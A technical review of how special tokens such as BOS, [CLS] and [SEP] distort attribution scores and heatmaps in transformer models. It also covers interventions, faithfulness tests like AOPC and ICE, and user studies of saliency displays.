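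The credit BOS receives also depends on whether activations are compared with zero. An earlier paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared pairs of sentence openings, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and multiplied each gradient by the difference between a neuron's activations in the two versions. A neuron at the BOS position has the same activation in both, so it scores exactly zero. ADAG has no such pairs and multiplies by the full activation, which is the difference from zero. Both results can be right because they measure different things. BOS gets no credit for the model's preference for "are" over "is", but it can get most of the credit for a neuron being active at all.

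The earlier paper also tests its selected neurons by setting all the others to their average activation over a dataset. At the BOS position, each neuron's average is the same as its actual activation, so this test can't show whether the model needs the neurons at that position.

Leaving BOS out makes it easier to tell neurons apart. ADAG groups neurons partly by the cosine similarity of their token scores. Suppose two neurons each get 80 per cent of their activation from BOS, and the rest comes from "Dallas" for one and "capital" for the other. Their similarity is 0.94 with BOS included and 0 without it.

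Excluding BOS can also hide a real difference between neurons. Suppose one neuron gets 90 per cent of its activation from BOS, 6 per cent from "Dallas" and 4 per cent from "capital", while another gets 10, 54 and 36 per cent from the same tokens. Their similarity is 0.23 with BOS and 1 without it, even though the two words supply a tenth of the first neuron's activation and nine tenths of the second's. The remaining scores also no longer add up to each neuron's activation.

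Words can also lose credit when the attention weights are held constant. If the word "not" makes a head move its attention to BOS, a later neuron may respond to the change in the head's output, but "not" gets no credit for moving the attention. The change shows up partly as a higher score for BOS, which ADAG then discards.

ADAG's groups of neurons affect the model's answers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Switching off the group that ADAG had labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7 per cent. This drop is good evidence for the choice of neurons, but the experiment doesn't test how much of their activation came from BOS.

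### BOS Summary

The constant vector of BOS is a result of the causal mask, and *BOS Summary* changes that mask. The mask $M$ is a matrix that the model adds to the query-key scores before softmax. An entry $M_{ij}$ is 0 if position $i$ may attend to position $j$, and $-\infty$ if it may not. In one chosen layer, while the model reads the prompt, the method sets the whole row for BOS to zero:

$$M_{0j} = 0 \quad \text{for all } j, \qquad o_0 = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \alpha_{0j}\, v_j$$

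BOS now collects a weighted mixture of all $n$ prompt tokens, including any image tokens. Later layers compute BOS's keys and values from this mixture, and other positions can attend to them. The rest of the mask stays the same, and the method requires no training.

The researchers checked whether BOS then carried information about its prompt. In two Qwen models that process images and text, they tried to match each BOS vector to its source among 500 inputs. At the best layer, they matched about 68 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 97 per cent in Qwen3-VL 8B, compared with 0.2 per cent by chance. Without the change, BOS was nearly the same for all inputs.

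The sink weakened in every model examined, but the share of attention on BOS fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL and by only 2 in Llama 3.1 8B. During image tasks, most of the attention that moved away from BOS went to the image in the Gemma models, while almost all of it went to the question and instructions in Qwen3-VL.

Massive activations might explain the small change in Llama. If BOS already has them when it collects the summary, RMSNorm would shrink the new information to almost nothing, so the BOS key would hardly change. But the BOS value vectors would hardly change either, which would make an improvement in Llama's answers harder to explain. The paper tested for prompt-specific information only in the Qwen models.

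The table gives each model's average score on four benchmarks. The other methods were direct answering, step-by-step prompting and two other ways of modifying the sink.

| Model | Type of task | Best other method | BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Images and text | 73.98 | 74.27 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Images and text | 77.26 | 78.62 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Images and text | 66.96 | 68.25 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Images and text | 72.69 | 73.88 |
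| Llama 3.1 8B | Text | 57.26 | 60.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Text | 69.34 | 70.78 |

The gain of 3.6 points for Llama is less impressive than it looks, because no other method did well on all four benchmarks. Compared with the best other method on each benchmark, BOS Summary scored 0.7 points higher in reading comprehension, 3.6 higher in logic and 0.9 higher in mathematics, but 2.9 lower in conversational question answering, an average gain of about 0.6. An earlier method, OutRo, also lets sink tokens attend to the whole input, but the reported gains from that step on video and audio-visual questions were only marginal.

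The experiments don't show whether the improvement comes from the new information in BOS or from the attention that moves to other tokens. The largest average gain occurred in Llama, where the sink barely weakened, which suggests that the information in BOS is responsible. But this is weak evidence because the comparison involves different models and benchmarks.

In an ordinary decoder, a score for BOS therefore measures the contribution of a constant, and the text controls the size of that contribution. The score can't be used to show that BOS contained evidence from the text. With BOS Summary, the score can include evidence from every word and every part of an image.

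Suppose the BOS position adds 0.6 to the score for an answer, of which 0.2 comes from its own constant vector, 0.3 from "Dallas" and 0.1 from "capital". A method that attributes everything at this position to the BOS token gives that token the full 0.6. Leaving BOS out of the explanation then removes the 0.4 that came from the words. A method that carries a separate vector for each token through the model can assign the 0.4 to "Dallas" and "capital", provided it uses the changed mask. It must also allow early positions to contain information from later words, because in the layers above the change, early positions can attend to the summary in BOS.

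To find out which case applies, one can run the model on two different texts and compare the vectors at the first position. If BOS comes first and the mask is strictly causal, the two vectors will be the same in every layer.

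## Whether the weight is deserved, and why standard tests miss the error

Unlike a decoder's BOS token, [SEP] and [CLS] can gather information from the text, so a high score for either may be correct. That depends on what information the token carries and whether the model uses that information.

### What [SEP] and punctuation carry

Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, trained small models called probes to predict properties of a sentence from each layer of pre-trained BERT-base. One probe estimated the number of words in the sentence from the average of the token vectors, including [SEP] but not [CLS] or padding. Its rounded estimates from the first layer were right for 91 per cent of sentences, compared with 44 per cent from the last.

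To find out which tokens the estimates relied on, the researchers multiplied each token's vector $h_i$ by the gradient of the probe's output $y$ with respect to the average vector:

$$s_i = \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{avg}} \cdot h_i$$

In the higher layers, [SEP] and full stops had the largest scores. Plots of the vectors were consistent with this. In the final layers, the vectors of [SEP] and full stops still formed a pattern according to their position in the sentence, but those of "the" and "and" didn't.

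[SEP] therefore holds some information, but it may not have collected any of it from the words. [SEP] comes last in a single sentence, so the position vector that BERT adds at the input nearly determines the length. The scores also have a zero-point problem, because the probe reads an average. This makes the gradient the same for every token, and a token scores highly if its vector extends far in the gradient's direction. A component that [SEP] has in every sentence could produce a high score without carrying any information about length, though this problem doesn't affect the plots.

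A probe is also trained to find whatever information is present, while a sentiment classifier reads only the final [CLS] vector and may not use the information in [SEP]. Testing whether a model uses that information requires changing the information.

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, did this for punctuation, which isn't a special token but often attracts attention in the same way. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on short logic problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set the vectors of the full stops and the question mark to zero in one layer at a time, or kept only those vectors and set the rest to zero. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in a layer if accuracy collapsed in the first case and stayed high in the second. This was true of five of GPT-2's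 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

Part of the GPT-2 result may follow from the set-up. The question mark ends the prompt, and a decoder normally predicts from its last position, so the question mark's vector has to contain the answer in late layers. The results for full stops are more informative. Setting the vectors at full stops to zero in any of the first five layers hurt GPT-2's accuracy. The researchers also replaced the vector at the first full stop with one from a different prompt and asked a question about that other prompt. When they made the swap in layer 4, the share of DeepSeek's answers that fitted the other prompt rose from about 20 to about 60 per cent. The effect in GPT-2 also peaked in layer 4, while the swap had almost no effect in Gemma. So some models, but not all, seem to store part of a sentence's content at its full stop.

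*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) tried to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's vectors. Determiners and punctuation worked best in the OPT, Phi and Llama models tested, and nouns were among the worst. Deleting all punctuation lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 43.0 to 41.9 per cent on the MMLU exam and from 38.8 to 35.9 per cent on BABILong, a test with long texts. These drops are weaker evidence than the reconstructions, because deleting punctuation can change a text's meaning and the comparison didn't include deleting the same number of other tokens.

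### What [CLS] gathers around [SEP]

Brunner and colleagues measured how strongly each hidden vector in pre-trained BERT responds to each input token by taking the length of the gradient and dividing it by the total for all tokens. On 408 sentence pairs, most vectors responded mainly to nearby tokens, but the [CLS] vector responded most to the tokens around the first [SEP], especially the two directly before and after it.

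They attribute this to pre-training, in which BERT uses [CLS] to predict whether the second sentence really followed the first. The border between the sentences is a good place to look for evidence of that, so a high score around [SEP] could be faithful for a sentence-pair task.

The two largest contributors, however, were the neighbours of [SEP] rather than [SEP] itself. BERT also adds a different segment vector to each sentence, so it may not need [SEP] to find the border. A film-review classifier with one sentence per input has no such border, although some of what the model learned in pre-training could survive fine-tuning. Brunner and colleagues' analysis of effective attention is also evidence against a large role for [SEP], since the middle-layer peak in attention to [SEP] had no effect on the heads' outputs.

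A score for a position differs from a score for the token at that position. In the same measurements, the median token accounted for only 10.7 per cent of the vector at its own position after the last layer. If [SEP] is typical, a high score for its position in a late layer is mostly due to other tokens.

### The case against leaving special tokens out

Many studies of BERT's attention consider only the attention between words. Rogers and colleagues warn that if attention to special tokens matters when the model makes a prediction, conclusions drawn from words alone don't seem warranted. They note, for example, that researchers have failed to recover full syntactic trees from the attention between words, but that part of the tree may be stored in [CLS].

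The warning is conditional, and the evidence from probes and gradients doesn't show whether the condition holds for a particular classifier. The warning applies to heatmaps as well as to studies of attention. Anyone who deletes [SEP] from a heatmap is assuming that its score was an error, which they would need to test.

### Five interventions

Whether a score is too high depends on the token's effect on the output, and that effect depends on how one intervenes. The table compares five ways of intervening on [SEP].

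| Intervention | What stays the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the token | The identity and order of the other tokens | Any later tokens move up one position, and attention shifts |
| Replace it with the mask token | Length and positions | The mask token has its own key and value, so attention shifts |
| Swap its vector for one from another token or text | Length and positions | Attention shifts if the new vector has a different key |
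| Set its value vector to zero | All attention weights in that layer | Attention may shift in later layers |
| Block attention to it | All value vectors in that layer | The other tokens' attention weights grow to fill the gap |

An idle head might give [SEP] 90 per cent of its attention. If the value vector of [SEP] is zero and those of the words average 2 in the direction that matters, the head outputs 0.2. Setting the value vector of [SEP] to zero changes nothing. Blocking attention to [SEP] raises the output to 2, and so does deleting the token if one ignores the shift in positions. Swapping in the [SEP] vector from another text changes nothing if the two vectors are alike. The result of replacing [SEP] with the mask token depends on how strongly the head attends to the mask token.

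An attention weight of 0.9 therefore greatly overstates what [SEP] adds to this head's output, but not how much [SEP] reduces the other tokens' contributions. Anyone who calls a score too high has to specify which effect it should match.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) makes a similar distinction for whole models. With dynamic routing, the model recomputes its attention after the input changes. With fixed routing, it keeps the attention weights from the original text, so the output changes mainly because the tokens' content has changed. Setting a value vector to zero is a form of fixed routing within one layer.

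*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* defends that choice. Changing a token's input vector also changes its query and key, which produces a different attention pattern from the one being explained. Value Zeroing avoids this and leaves the token's own vector in place, so the token can still take in information from others. However, the paper's faithfulness test replaces input tokens with an "unknown" token and lets the attention shift. This mismatch may partly explain why even Value Zeroing reached a correlation of only 0.31.

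### Inputs unlike any in training

Deletion tests are especially risky for special tokens. Every BERT training input starts with [CLS] and contains at least one [SEP]. Without [CLS], a classifier would read its prediction from the vector of an ordinary word. The output could then change sharply because the input was unlike any in training, as with the jump in loss when BOS is removed from models always trained with it.

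Masking disturbs the model less, at least for words. Modarressi and colleagues chose it for their AOPC tests because masked text resembles BERT's pre-training data. That argument doesn't extend to [CLS] and [SEP], which pre-training never masks. It may not even hold for words, because fine-tuning normally uses complete texts. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) argues that masked text is out of distribution for such a classifier, which makes the faithfulness measure invalid. It proposes including masked texts in the fine-tuning.

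Zeroing whole vectors can also have strange effects. In layer 4 of GPT-2, Chauhan and colleagues kept the question mark and set all full stops to zero. Accuracy was high when they zeroed nearly all the other tokens too, and it fell as they restored more of them. They suspect that the restored tokens dilute the information at the question mark. Since restoring original content made the answers worse, one can't treat a zeroed vector simply as missing information.

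A swap has the advantage that the new vector comes from a real input. To test [SEP] in a film-review classifier, one could replace its middle-layer vector with the one from another review of the same length. If the prediction stayed the same across many swaps, the classifier probably didn't use text-specific information at [SEP]. [SEP] could still have a constant effect, which swapping between texts wouldn't remove.

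### The blind spot of masking tests

The AOPC test for DecompX masks only words, so a wrong score for [SEP] doesn't affect a method's result if the words are still ranked in the same order.

The table uses the text "a truly great film" followed by [SEP], leaving out [CLS] for simplicity. It shows two invented explanations and how much masking each token alone lowers the probability of "positive".

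| Token | Explanation A (%) | Explanation B (%) | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 50 | 9 | 0.35 |
| truly | 20 | 5 | 0.06 |
| film | 15 | 4 | 0.04 |
| a | 10 | 2 | 0.02 |
| [SEP] | 5 | 80 | 0.01 |

Both explanations rank the words in the same order, so the test masks "great" first, then "truly", "film" and "a". Suppose the probability has fallen by 0.35 after the first step and by 0.40, 0.42 and 0.43 after the next three. The average drop is 0.40 for both explanations, although B gives [SEP] sixteen times the score that A does.

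Modarressi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the importance of special tokens doesn't affect their results, because the perturbed input must keep those tokens. This constraint also explains how leaving out the biases could inflate [SEP]'s attribution in their example while barely changing AOPC.

Allowing the test to mask [SEP] would only partly solve the problem. Under explanation B, the test would mask [SEP] first, and the average over four steps would drop to about 0.30. But AOPC uses only the order of the scores. If B gave [SEP] 40 per cent instead of 80 and shared the rest among the words in the same proportions, [SEP] would still rank first and the result would be the same. The test would also have to mask a token that was never masked during BERT's training.

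### Measures that can detect the error

The next table applies several measures to the two explanations. It assumes that human annotators marked "truly" and "great" as the important words.

| Measure | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, masking words only | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AOPC, masking [SEP] as well | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Sum of the scores (%) | 100 | 100 |
| Rank correlation with single effects, words only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
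| Rank correlation with single effects, all tokens | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Share of the score on annotated words (%) | 70 | 14 |

**Additivity.** Checking whether the scores add up to the model's output misses this error because B moves credit from the words to [SEP] without changing the total. The check does catch errors that change the total, such as leaving the biases out of DecompX, which produces scores that don't add up to the class score. AbsDot scores always add up to the class score, however much of the bias goes to [SEP]. The check also needs the raw scores, since percentages always add up to 100.

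Rank correlation between the scores and the effects of changing single tokens detects the error, but only if the comparison includes [SEP]. It becomes less sensitive as texts get longer. If the scores ranked a text's 24 words perfectly but put [SEP] first instead of last, the correlation would fall only from 1 to 0.77. On the grammar sentences in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, raw attention had correlations of −0.10 before fine-tuning and −0.07 after it, no better than random scores, which had correlations of about zero.

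**The share of the total score on annotated words** depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* also used this measure, taking the words that determine the correct grammatical form as the annotated words. Raw attention gave these words a smaller share than random scores did. Every method's scores added up to one, so any weight on [CLS] or [SEP] reduced the share. However, the measure assumes the model uses the annotated words. If a classifier did read something from [SEP], a faithful attribution would do poorly on this measure.

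Soft perturbation also depends on the size of the scores. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposed masking random parts of each token's embedding according to its score, instead of removing whole tokens. The version Huang and Chan analyse keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score and otherwise sets it to zero. If the test perturbs only the words, it keeps 0.95 words on average under explanation A and 0.20 under explanation B. B would probably do worse on sufficiency, which measures how well the kept tokens preserve the output, because so little of the text is left.

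Huang and Chan show that this can distort comparisons between methods. With Llama 3.1 8B on IMDB reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and got 0.132 for sufficiency. Gradient scores kept only 21 tokens and got 0.087. The researchers correct for this by raising each method's scores $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected fraction $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

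$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models tested.

The correction only partly hides an inflated score for [SEP], so the error can still affect the test's result even though the test never perturbs that token. With $\pi = 0.5$, the test would keep "great" with a probability of 0.73 under explanation A and 0.58 under B. B's smaller scores have to be raised to a lower power to reach the same average, which makes the probabilities of keeping each word more alike.

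Perturbing the special tokens as well could make the test worse by rewarding explanations that over-weight BOS. If an explanation correctly gave BOS a low score, the test would remove BOS from most samples, and some models predict very badly without it.

### ICE and random baselines

Masking tests have another weakness, which is that removing almost any tokens from a text changes the output. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare each explanation with random choices. They keep the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest scores, intervene on the rest, and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

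$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{s(x^r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the prediction score for the full text, $s(x^r)$ the score after the intervention, and $s(\emptyset)$ the score for an empty text. The calculation is repeated for 50 random sets of the same size. The explanation's win rate is the percentage of these sets that it beats.

They use two interventions, which they call operators. Deletion removes the remaining tokens, while retrieval infill replaces them with tokens from other texts, avoiding any that would indicate the label. Infill keeps the length of the text, but the result is still hardly natural language. They also use masking for encoders such as BERT, but on GPT-2 it produced degenerate outputs. Attention scores on GPT-2 had a win rate of 59.8 per cent with deletion and about 13 per cent with masking.

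The choice of operator can change the result of the evaluation. In the paper's worked example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive and an empty text 0.50. The explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". With deletion, the score is 0.72, which preserves 79 per cent of the difference between the first two scores, and the win rate is 92 per cent. With infill, the score is 0.61, which preserves only 39 per cent, and the win rate is 68 per cent.

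The full experiment covered seven decoder models, four English datasets, and attention and gradient scores, for 56 configurations per operator. With deletion, 18 of the 56 had a win rate below 50 per cent, so their highest-scored tokens preserved the prediction less well than random ones. Fourteen of the 18 used gradient scores. Some of the 18 results may be noise, because the published confidence intervals extend up to 5.5 points on either side and nine of the win rates are less than 5.5 points below 50 per cent. Others are far lower, such as 29.5 per cent for gradient scores with GPT-2 on e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

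Ties also lower win rates slightly, because a random set identical to the explanation's doesn't count as a win. In a text of five tokens with two selected, one random set in ten is identical, so a random explanation has an expected win rate of 45 per cent rather than 50. This hardly matters for texts of normal length.

Basu and Chakraborty count a result above 55 per cent as positive evidence. Switching from deletion to infill moved five of the 28 attention results across that threshold. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 3B on e-SNLI, which fell from 86.4 to 42.6 per cent. On IMDB, infill gave higher win rates than deletion for most models. Deleting four fifths of a long review probably damages the input so much that differences between explanations are harder to detect.

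### High scores on the first word

Basu and Chakraborty report that when gradient-based attribution failed, it tended to give the highest score to function words at the start of the sentence. They list four examples from Llama 3.1 8B on SST-2. In three of them, "a" scored higher than the sentiment words: "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive" in the first text; "tender, heartfelt" in the second; and "fast, funny, enjoyable" in the third. In the fourth, the top-scoring word was "uses". All four examples had a win rate of 0 per cent with both operators.

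This resembles over-weighting of special tokens, and an attention sink may be the cause, because the first token of a text can become a sink when BOS is missing. "Uses" is a verb, which suggests that position matters more than the type of word, though this is only one example. If an instruction came before the review, "a" wasn't the first token the model received, and the sink would have been elsewhere. The study didn't measure attention sinks, so it can't show whether one was the cause.

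Basu and Chakraborty also ran their test on BERT-base, using 500 SST-2 texts. The perturbation method LIME did significantly better than random on 11.4 per cent of them, while integrated gradients, attention and gradient scores never did. Those zeros are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem, because with 100 random sets the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. If the correction for multiple tests covers all 500 texts, at least 50 must reach that minimum before any can count as significant, so a method could beat every random set on 49 texts and still get zero.

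On e-SNLI, the win rates of three decoder models had almost no correlation (all weaker than 0.04) with how well the selected tokens matched the words human annotators had marked. An explanation that puts most of its score on annotated words may therefore be no more faithful than one that doesn't, which limits what agreement with annotators can show about [SEP].

ICE also misses errors in the scores of special tokens. For encoders, the empty text still contains [CLS], so the calculation subtracts whatever [CLS] contributes on its own and measures how much of the words' contribution the selected tokens preserve. If an explanation selects only among the words, its score for [CLS] can be 5 or 80 per cent without changing the win rate.

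## How heatmaps mislead readers, and what to report instead

Masking tests use only the ranking of the words by score, but readers of a heatmap also see how dark each word is. Many heatmaps give the darkest shade to the highest score, so an inflated score for [SEP] can make the words almost white without changing the method's test results.

### One set of scores, three heatmaps

The table shows invented attribution scores for "a deep and meaningful film." They add up to 3.4, which is how far the model's score for "positive" exceeds its score for "negative". The last three columns represent three heatmaps and give each token's colour as a percentage of the darkest shade. A minus sign means the token is red, which marks evidence against "positive". The first heatmap includes every token. The second hides [CLS] and [SEP] but keeps the same colour scale. The third hides them too, and rescales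 the colours so that the highest-scored word gets the darkest shade.

| Token | Score | Raw (%) | Special tokens hidden (%) | Hidden, then rescaled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.5 | 25 | – | – |
| a | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| deep | 0.3 | 15 | 15 | 50 |
| and | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| meaningful | 0.6 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| film | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 17 |
| . | −0.1 | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| [SEP] | 2.0 | 100 | – | – |

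In the first heatmap, "meaningful" is pale and "film" is almost white, so a reader would conclude that the words hardly mattered. That is correct if [SEP] really contributed 2.0 and wrong if the method over-weighted it, but the colours are the same in both cases. In the second heatmap the words are just as pale, and the reader can no longer see why. The third looks like a clear explanation based on "deep" and "meaningful", although the words and the full stop account for only 0.9 of the 3.4, or 26 per cent. It would look the same if the scores for the words and the full stop were all a tenth as large.

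Every review starts with the same [CLS] vector, so the [CLS] score of 0.5 may be a constant push towards "positive", which readers can mistake for evidence from the review as a whole. If comparing reviews shows that [CLS] scores about 0.5 in both good and bad ones, its score is not evidence about this review.

Special tokens can also push words off a list of the highest-scored tokens. The top three here are [SEP], "meaningful" and [CLS], so "deep" is left off. The colours also depend on the zero point. If the method had left out biases that add 0.2 to the score for "film", that score would be −0.1 instead of 0.1, and a reader would mistake weak support for opposition.

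### How people read coloured text

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 review sentences each, with a random shade of red behind every word. The participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, but a word of the same shade got a lower rating when more of the other words were darker. One participant gave "Best" a 2 because the other words were a deeper red. Ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, and some participants treated very pale words as if they had no colour.

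A dark [SEP] could make the other words paler and lower their rank. The effect of rank reappeared when the researchers replaced random scores with integrated gradients, but not in a study with German sentences. Bar charts removed the effect of word length but not the effect of rank.

Readers may also dismiss a high score because the token seems unimportant. One participant rated a full stop highlighted in red only 3, unsure why a full stop would matter. A reader who reasons this way would ignore a heavily highlighted [SEP], which is harmless if the score is inflated but a mistake if the model relies on the token.

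The colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word looks to readers. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) analysed how 100 people rated the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences. With random scores, a darker word on the left tended to raise a word's rating if the two formed a phrase, such as "New York". Darker neighbours that didn't form a phrase with the word tended to lower its rating. But with real SHAP scores, the right-hand word in a phrase could shift the rating in either direction. If the lowering effect extends to special tokens, a dark [CLS] would make the first word of a text look less important. Jacovi and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other settings.

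In *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol*, Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023) tested whether attention from [CLS] helps people label texts. They averaged this attention over the heads in the last layer of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. A hundred employees of a data science firm labelled 100 texts each, with the words shaded blue according to [CLS] attention, LIME, SHAP or random scores. Half of the employees judged the sentiment of film reviews, and the rest did one of two tasks on film genres. The table gives the average response time and accuracy.

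| Task | [CLS] attention | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 10.52 s, 96.1% | 10.83 s, 96.4% | 10.74 s, 95.4% | 11.21 s, 95.2% |
| First genre task | 9.13 s, 80.9% | 8.72 s, 79.1% | 8.74 s, 80.4% | 8.79 s, 79.9% |
| Second genre task | 10.85 s, 85.9% | 11.25 s, 84.9% | 11.66 s, 80.0% | 12.28 s, 83.0% |

People chose labels significantly faster with [CLS] attention shading than with random shading in the sentiment task and the second genre task, but not in the first genre task. Because the experiment used only texts the model had classified correctly, shading the words a person would use to choose the label would help even if the model had used other words. The results therefore support the plausibility of [CLS] attention, but not its faithfulness.

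All three studies coloured only the words of the text, and no user study seems to have isolated the effect of special tokens on readers. The nearest evidence comes from *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which presents an interactive tool for exploring attention and reports interviews with experts about it. The tool showed that many heads in GPT-2 give most of their attention to the first token, which surprised all the experts interviewed about this pattern. If specialists don't expect it, other readers are unlikely to allow for it.

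### Bias among the remaining tokens

Removing special tokens doesn't make an explanation unbiased. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) fine-tuned BERT and a newer encoder, ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another contained only full stops and commas, and in the third each sequence was a shuffled set of different punctuation marks. They reasoned that because there was nothing to learn, an unbiased method should choose every position and token type equally often.

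They applied six attribution methods to models trained from ten random seeds. After discarding the scores of [CLS] and [SEP], they recorded the highest-scored token in each sequence. They compared these choices with an even spread, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. They also used this distance to compare seeds with each other and methods with each other. The table shows the distance from an even spread, averaged over the six methods.

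| Dataset | Position bias: BERT | Position bias: ModernBERT | Lexical bias: BERT | Lexical bias: ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Shuffled punctuation | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

ModernBERT's explanations depend less on position than BERT's, but more on the type of token. Kamp and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, though two models are too few to show that reducing one bias generally increases the other. The plain gradient's choice of positions differed most from the other methods' choices in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. In ModernBERT, it strongly favoured the first word position on the sequences of full stops and commas.

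Some of this bias may be faithful to the model. A model trained on random labels can still respond to whatever token comes first, and a method that highlights that token would then be right. The disagreement between methods is better evidence of a problem, because the methods were applied to the same models.

Two common masking measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, were close to zero for every method on the shuffled punctuation, so they didn't reveal the plain gradient's bias. They do suggest that the chosen tokens hardly affected the model's output, but a rescaled heatmap would still show the highest-scored token in each sequence in the darkest shade.

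In a second experiment, the same two models learned to recognise causal statements, with F1 scores above 0.98. Each text contained three causal or three non-causal sentences, and the researchers presented them in all six orders. An unbiased method should find its top token equally often in the first, second and third sentence. With BERT, the methods slightly favoured the last sentence. [SEP] comes directly after that sentence, but the researchers didn't test whether that was the reason.

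### Explanations trained on human judgements

A method can also learn to highlight the words that people would choose. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a small network, ExpNet, to do this from BERT's attention. For each token, ExpNet receives the attention from [CLS] to the token and from the token to [CLS] in each of the last layer's 12 heads, which makes 24 numbers. It returns the probability that a person would mark the token as important.

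The training data came from three tasks: sentiment (SST-2), hate speech (HateXplain), and grammatical acceptability (CoLA). People had marked the important words in HateXplain, while a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, marked most of the other training texts. In each test, ExpNet trained on two tasks and explained the third, where the words marked by human annotators served as the correct answers. Methods were scored by F1, which balances the share of marked words that a method finds against the share of its chosen words that are marked.

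| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Best of 12 other methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

The comparison favours ExpNet, because it could vary how many words it marked. The other methods had to mark a fixed number, 15 on CoLA. That was nearly the whole sentence in most cases, since they found 88 to 100 per cent of the words annotators had marked, but only about a fifth of the words they marked were correct. Marking every word would give an F1 of about 0.35, close to what all 12 methods scored.

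On SST-2, the selection procedure Mihaila describes picks a fixed three tokens per review and has no step that excludes special tokens. If [CLS] and [SEP] were two of the three, rollout could identify at most one important word per review, which may help explain why it did worse than random choice.

An explanation can match human judgement more closely without being more faithful, as one of Mihaila's experiments shows. In the last layer, attention from a word to [CLS] changes only the final vector at that word, which the classifier never uses. Half of ExpNet's inputs therefore describe a step that can't affect the prediction. Yet on HateXplain, a version of ExpNet that used only this half matched human judgement best, scoring 0.503, higher than the full network. These attention weights may still correlate with something the model uses, because they come from vectors in the layer below.

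Annotators mark only words, so ExpNet isn't trained to give [SEP] credit, even if a classifier relies on it. Its scores are also risky for finding errors, because ExpNet learns only from correct predictions and, when the classifier is wrong, may still highlight the words that would have justified the right answer. Mihaila prefers agreement with people as a standard partly because masking tests create unnatural inputs. That criticism is fair, but agreement with people doesn't measure the same thing as masking tests. Basu and Chakraborty found almost no relation between the two on e-SNLI.

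Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, also train a method on attention, but with a different target. Their method, AT2, removes random parts of a prompt and records how the probability of a language model's answer changes. It then learns one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$, so that the scores

$$w_i = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_i^{\ell h}$$

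predict these changes. Here $a_i^{\ell h}$ is the attention that the answer gives to part $i$ of the prompt. A head that usually attends to irrelevant words can get a coefficient near zero. After training, AT2 explains a new answer without further removals, about as accurately as methods that need many of them. Both methods therefore learn from attention, but only AT2 learns from effects on the output. In its tests it scored parts of documents or of a model's reasoning, so the results don't show how well it would score BOS.

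### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it preserves | What it conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Hide special tokens | The words' scores | The score it removes |
| Hide, then rescale | The words' proportions | Their share of the total, and differences between texts |
| Show special tokens and biases as separate entries | All the scores and their total | Whether a special token's score reflects the text |
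| Use a baseline with the same special tokens | The words' combined effect relative to an empty text | The effect of the special tokens |
| Intervene on the special tokens | The link to the model's output | Effects that the chosen intervention doesn't change |

Researchers often hide special tokens, as in the study by Kamp and colleagues and in ADAG, which leaves out BOS. This does little harm if they report how much of the total attribution they removed.

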